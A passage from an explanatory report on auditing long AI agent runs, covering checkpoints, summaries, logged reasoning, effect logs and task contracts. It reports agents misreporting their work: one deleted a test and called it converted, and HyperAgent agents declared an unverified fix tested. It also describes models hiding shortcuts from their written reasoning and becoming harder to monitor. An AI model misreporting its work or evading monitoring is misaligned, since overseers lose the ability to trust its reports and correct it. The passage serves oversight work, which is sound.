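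The best aid to a reader is probably a *state checkpoint*, a record of where the run stands at a given moment. This is different from the hash checkpoints that protect a log from later edits. For the refund agent, a state checkpoint could contain:

- the original task and any approved changes to it
- finished and unfinished work
- the beliefs the agent is relying on, each with the step it came from
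- the relevant records in the payment system

In a run of 1,000 calls, the harness could save 20 checkpoints of the agent's beliefs, one every 50 calls. An engineer can compare them with the payment system's history and look for the first one that contains a false belief. If the checkpoint after call 350 is correct and the one after call 400 is wrong, the error entered in the 50 calls between them, so the engineer has to read 5% of the log in detail.

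This works only if the error appears in the checkpoint. A model that lists its own assumptions may leave out the one that turns out to be false, so the harness should copy outside records directly into the checkpoint wherever it can. An engineer may also have to look further back if an earlier error disappeared and then returned.

Developers often also save checkpoints so they can restart a failed run, but Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would probably have repeated it.

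### Summaries that replace what the model saw

Long runs also change what the model has in front of it. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so many harnesses shorten the history when it gets too long:

1. The harness selects older messages and tool results.
2. A language model writes a summary of them.
3. The harness replaces the originals with the summary in the next input.
4. The agent makes its later decisions from the summary.

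The summary may lose the detail that reveals a failure. For example, the refund agent's empty lookup result was ambiguous, but the summary could turn it into the definite claim "no earlier refund for order 1182". Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can even turn "not checked" into "verified".

They describe a similar loss in a run of HyperAgent, a multi-agent coding system. The agents were supposed to fix a slider that blocked other controls in a plotting program. One agent wrote a test and ran it, but the test opened a window that a person had to operate, and its only output was a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem was resolved and listed the steps a user would take, adding that the output was "just an example". The planning agent dropped this qualification, declared the solution tested and ended the run.

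Repeated summarizing makes such losses more likely. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular qualification, the qualification has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of surviving ten rounds.

If the harness stores only the current conversation, the log loses any original result that a summary has replaced. If it stores only the original messages, the reader may assume that the model still had a fact that the summary had removed. The harness should therefore record each summary as a separate event, with its full text, the model and prompt that produced it, and the IDs of the messages it replaced. It should also keep the original messages in the log for as long as privacy rules allow.

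The harness can also protect later decisions by storing important facts outside the conversation, each with its source, time and status. The refund agent's entry would then record that the lookup returned an empty list and that nobody had confirmed whether it finished. Wang and colleagues say that when a new observation makes a fact outdated, it should also invalidate the conclusions based on that fact. The harness must therefore be able to identify those conclusions.

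Teams can test whether summaries preserve what matters by comparing the agent's later decisions with and without the summaries. ACON, a method that revises its summarizing instructions based on past failures, reduced the largest input by 26% to 54% on three benchmarks and improved the agents' success, perhaps partly by removing distractions.

Models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text, so keeping a fact in the input doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. A log can show that the earlier refund was in the model's input when it decided to pay, but not whether that fact influenced the decision.

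### Reasoning missing from the log

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and a harness can log this text where the provider makes it available. Reviewers can use it to decide what to investigate. For example, the coding agent that deleted a test and reported it as converted had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of what led to an action.

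The reasoning recorded in logs may also be getting less complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make agents easier to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

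Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, which would have looked like an improvement to a reader who counted only admitted shortcuts, but it did not necessarily take fewer of them.

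A team should treat an agent's logged reasoning as a claim to check against the recorded actions. For an important decision, it can also test the stated reason with replays. Suppose a refund agent writes that it is paying because it found no earlier refund. The team can replay the decision with the lookup changed to show one. If the agent still pays in most replays, the stated reason didn't determine the decision. If it stops paying, the lookup result mattered, but other unstated reasons may have mattered too. Replays show how the model tends to behave, which may differ from what happened in the original run.

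### Effects that nobody records

A long run gives an agent more opportunities to change other systems. Wang and colleagues' statistics provide little evidence about such changes, because in 92 of their 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

If the reply to a refund request is lost, a retry can pay the refund twice. The agent's log doesn't show whether a retry is safe, because it contains a request with no result whether or not the request arrived.

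Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this problem. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In 56% to 74% of LIMBO episodes, frontier models repeated a change that was still in progress or had been delivered again.

Services can prevent many duplicates with an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies a repeated request. In LIMBO, adding a key to every change reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But a model writes each request from scratch, so the second attempt may differ slightly from the first. If the harness calculates the key from the request's text, the payment system may treat the retry as a new refund. A key based on the order and the original refund decision would avoid this, although a customer entitled to two partial refunds would then need two separate decisions.

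Restoring an agent from a checkpoint carries the same risk. The restored agent has no record of the payment, but the money has still left the shop's account. The start and end entries that guard against crashes can also help if the harness keeps them in a separate *effect log* that survives the restart. Before repeating an action, the harness checks this log and queries the service about any action without an end entry.

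If a short delay is acceptable, the harness can also hold actions that affect outside systems in a queue until they pass a check. For example, it could prepare all the day's refunds, compare the totals with the order prices, and only then send them to the payment system. Any mistakes the check detects can be corrected before the refunds are sent.

An effect log covers only the actions that pass through the harness. A script can bypass the harness, which is one reason to keep a second writer outside it. Some consequences also don't appear in any log the company can obtain. If an agent emails a supplier the wrong delivery date, the mail gateway records the message, but the company may have no record of the truck the supplier then sends. Restricting the agent to a known list of systems lets an investigator know where to look, but not what people outside those systems did in response.

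### Steps that never happened

A log contains what the agent did, so a reader can easily miss what it should have done but didn't. If an agent never compares its refunds with the order prices, the trace has no span showing that it skipped this check. In a run of 1,000 calls, the many checks the agent did perform can also make its work look thorough.

A rule that lists required calls catches some of these gaps. Wang and colleagues describe a broader *task contract*, fixed before the run starts. It records the outcome the user wants, what is outside the task, the evidence that will count as success, the limits on the run and the actions the agent may take.

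They also propose a measure of how many required checks took place:

coverage = required checks that ran before their deadline ÷ all required checks

Overall coverage, the share of required checks that an agent completed, can be close to 100% in a long run even when one kind of check never happened. Suppose an agent's contract requires three checks for each refund: a completed lookup, a comparison of the total with the order's price, and a message to the customer. It also requires one final comparison of all the refunds with the payment system. A run of 200 refunds therefore requires 601 checks. If the agent skips only the final comparison, coverage is 600 ÷ 601, or 99.8%. Teams should therefore calculate coverage separately for each kind of check, which would show 0% for the final comparison.

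Coverage counts the checks that ran, regardless of their quality. In the HyperAgent run, the planning agent treated the test as passed although nobody had operated the slider. A contract that required a record of the slider's behavior would have exposed this, but one that required only "a test" might not have.

Contracts can also include a rule for lack of progress. For example, the harness could alert a person after five identical messages saying that the agent is waiting. Such a rule would have ended the renamed-account run much sooner, but an agent that words each message differently could avoid triggering it.

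Claude judged that a task contract would have covered the error in 67% of the 95 runs. This figure is also an estimate, and it assumes the contract is correct. In 13 runs the fault arose during task setup, and in ten of these a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task. A contract based on the manager's version would have preserved the mistake, so the harness should copy the user's original request into the contract and log any later change and who approved it.

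A contract also can't include a requirement that nobody thought of, so coverage could be 100% in a run that paid a customer twice.
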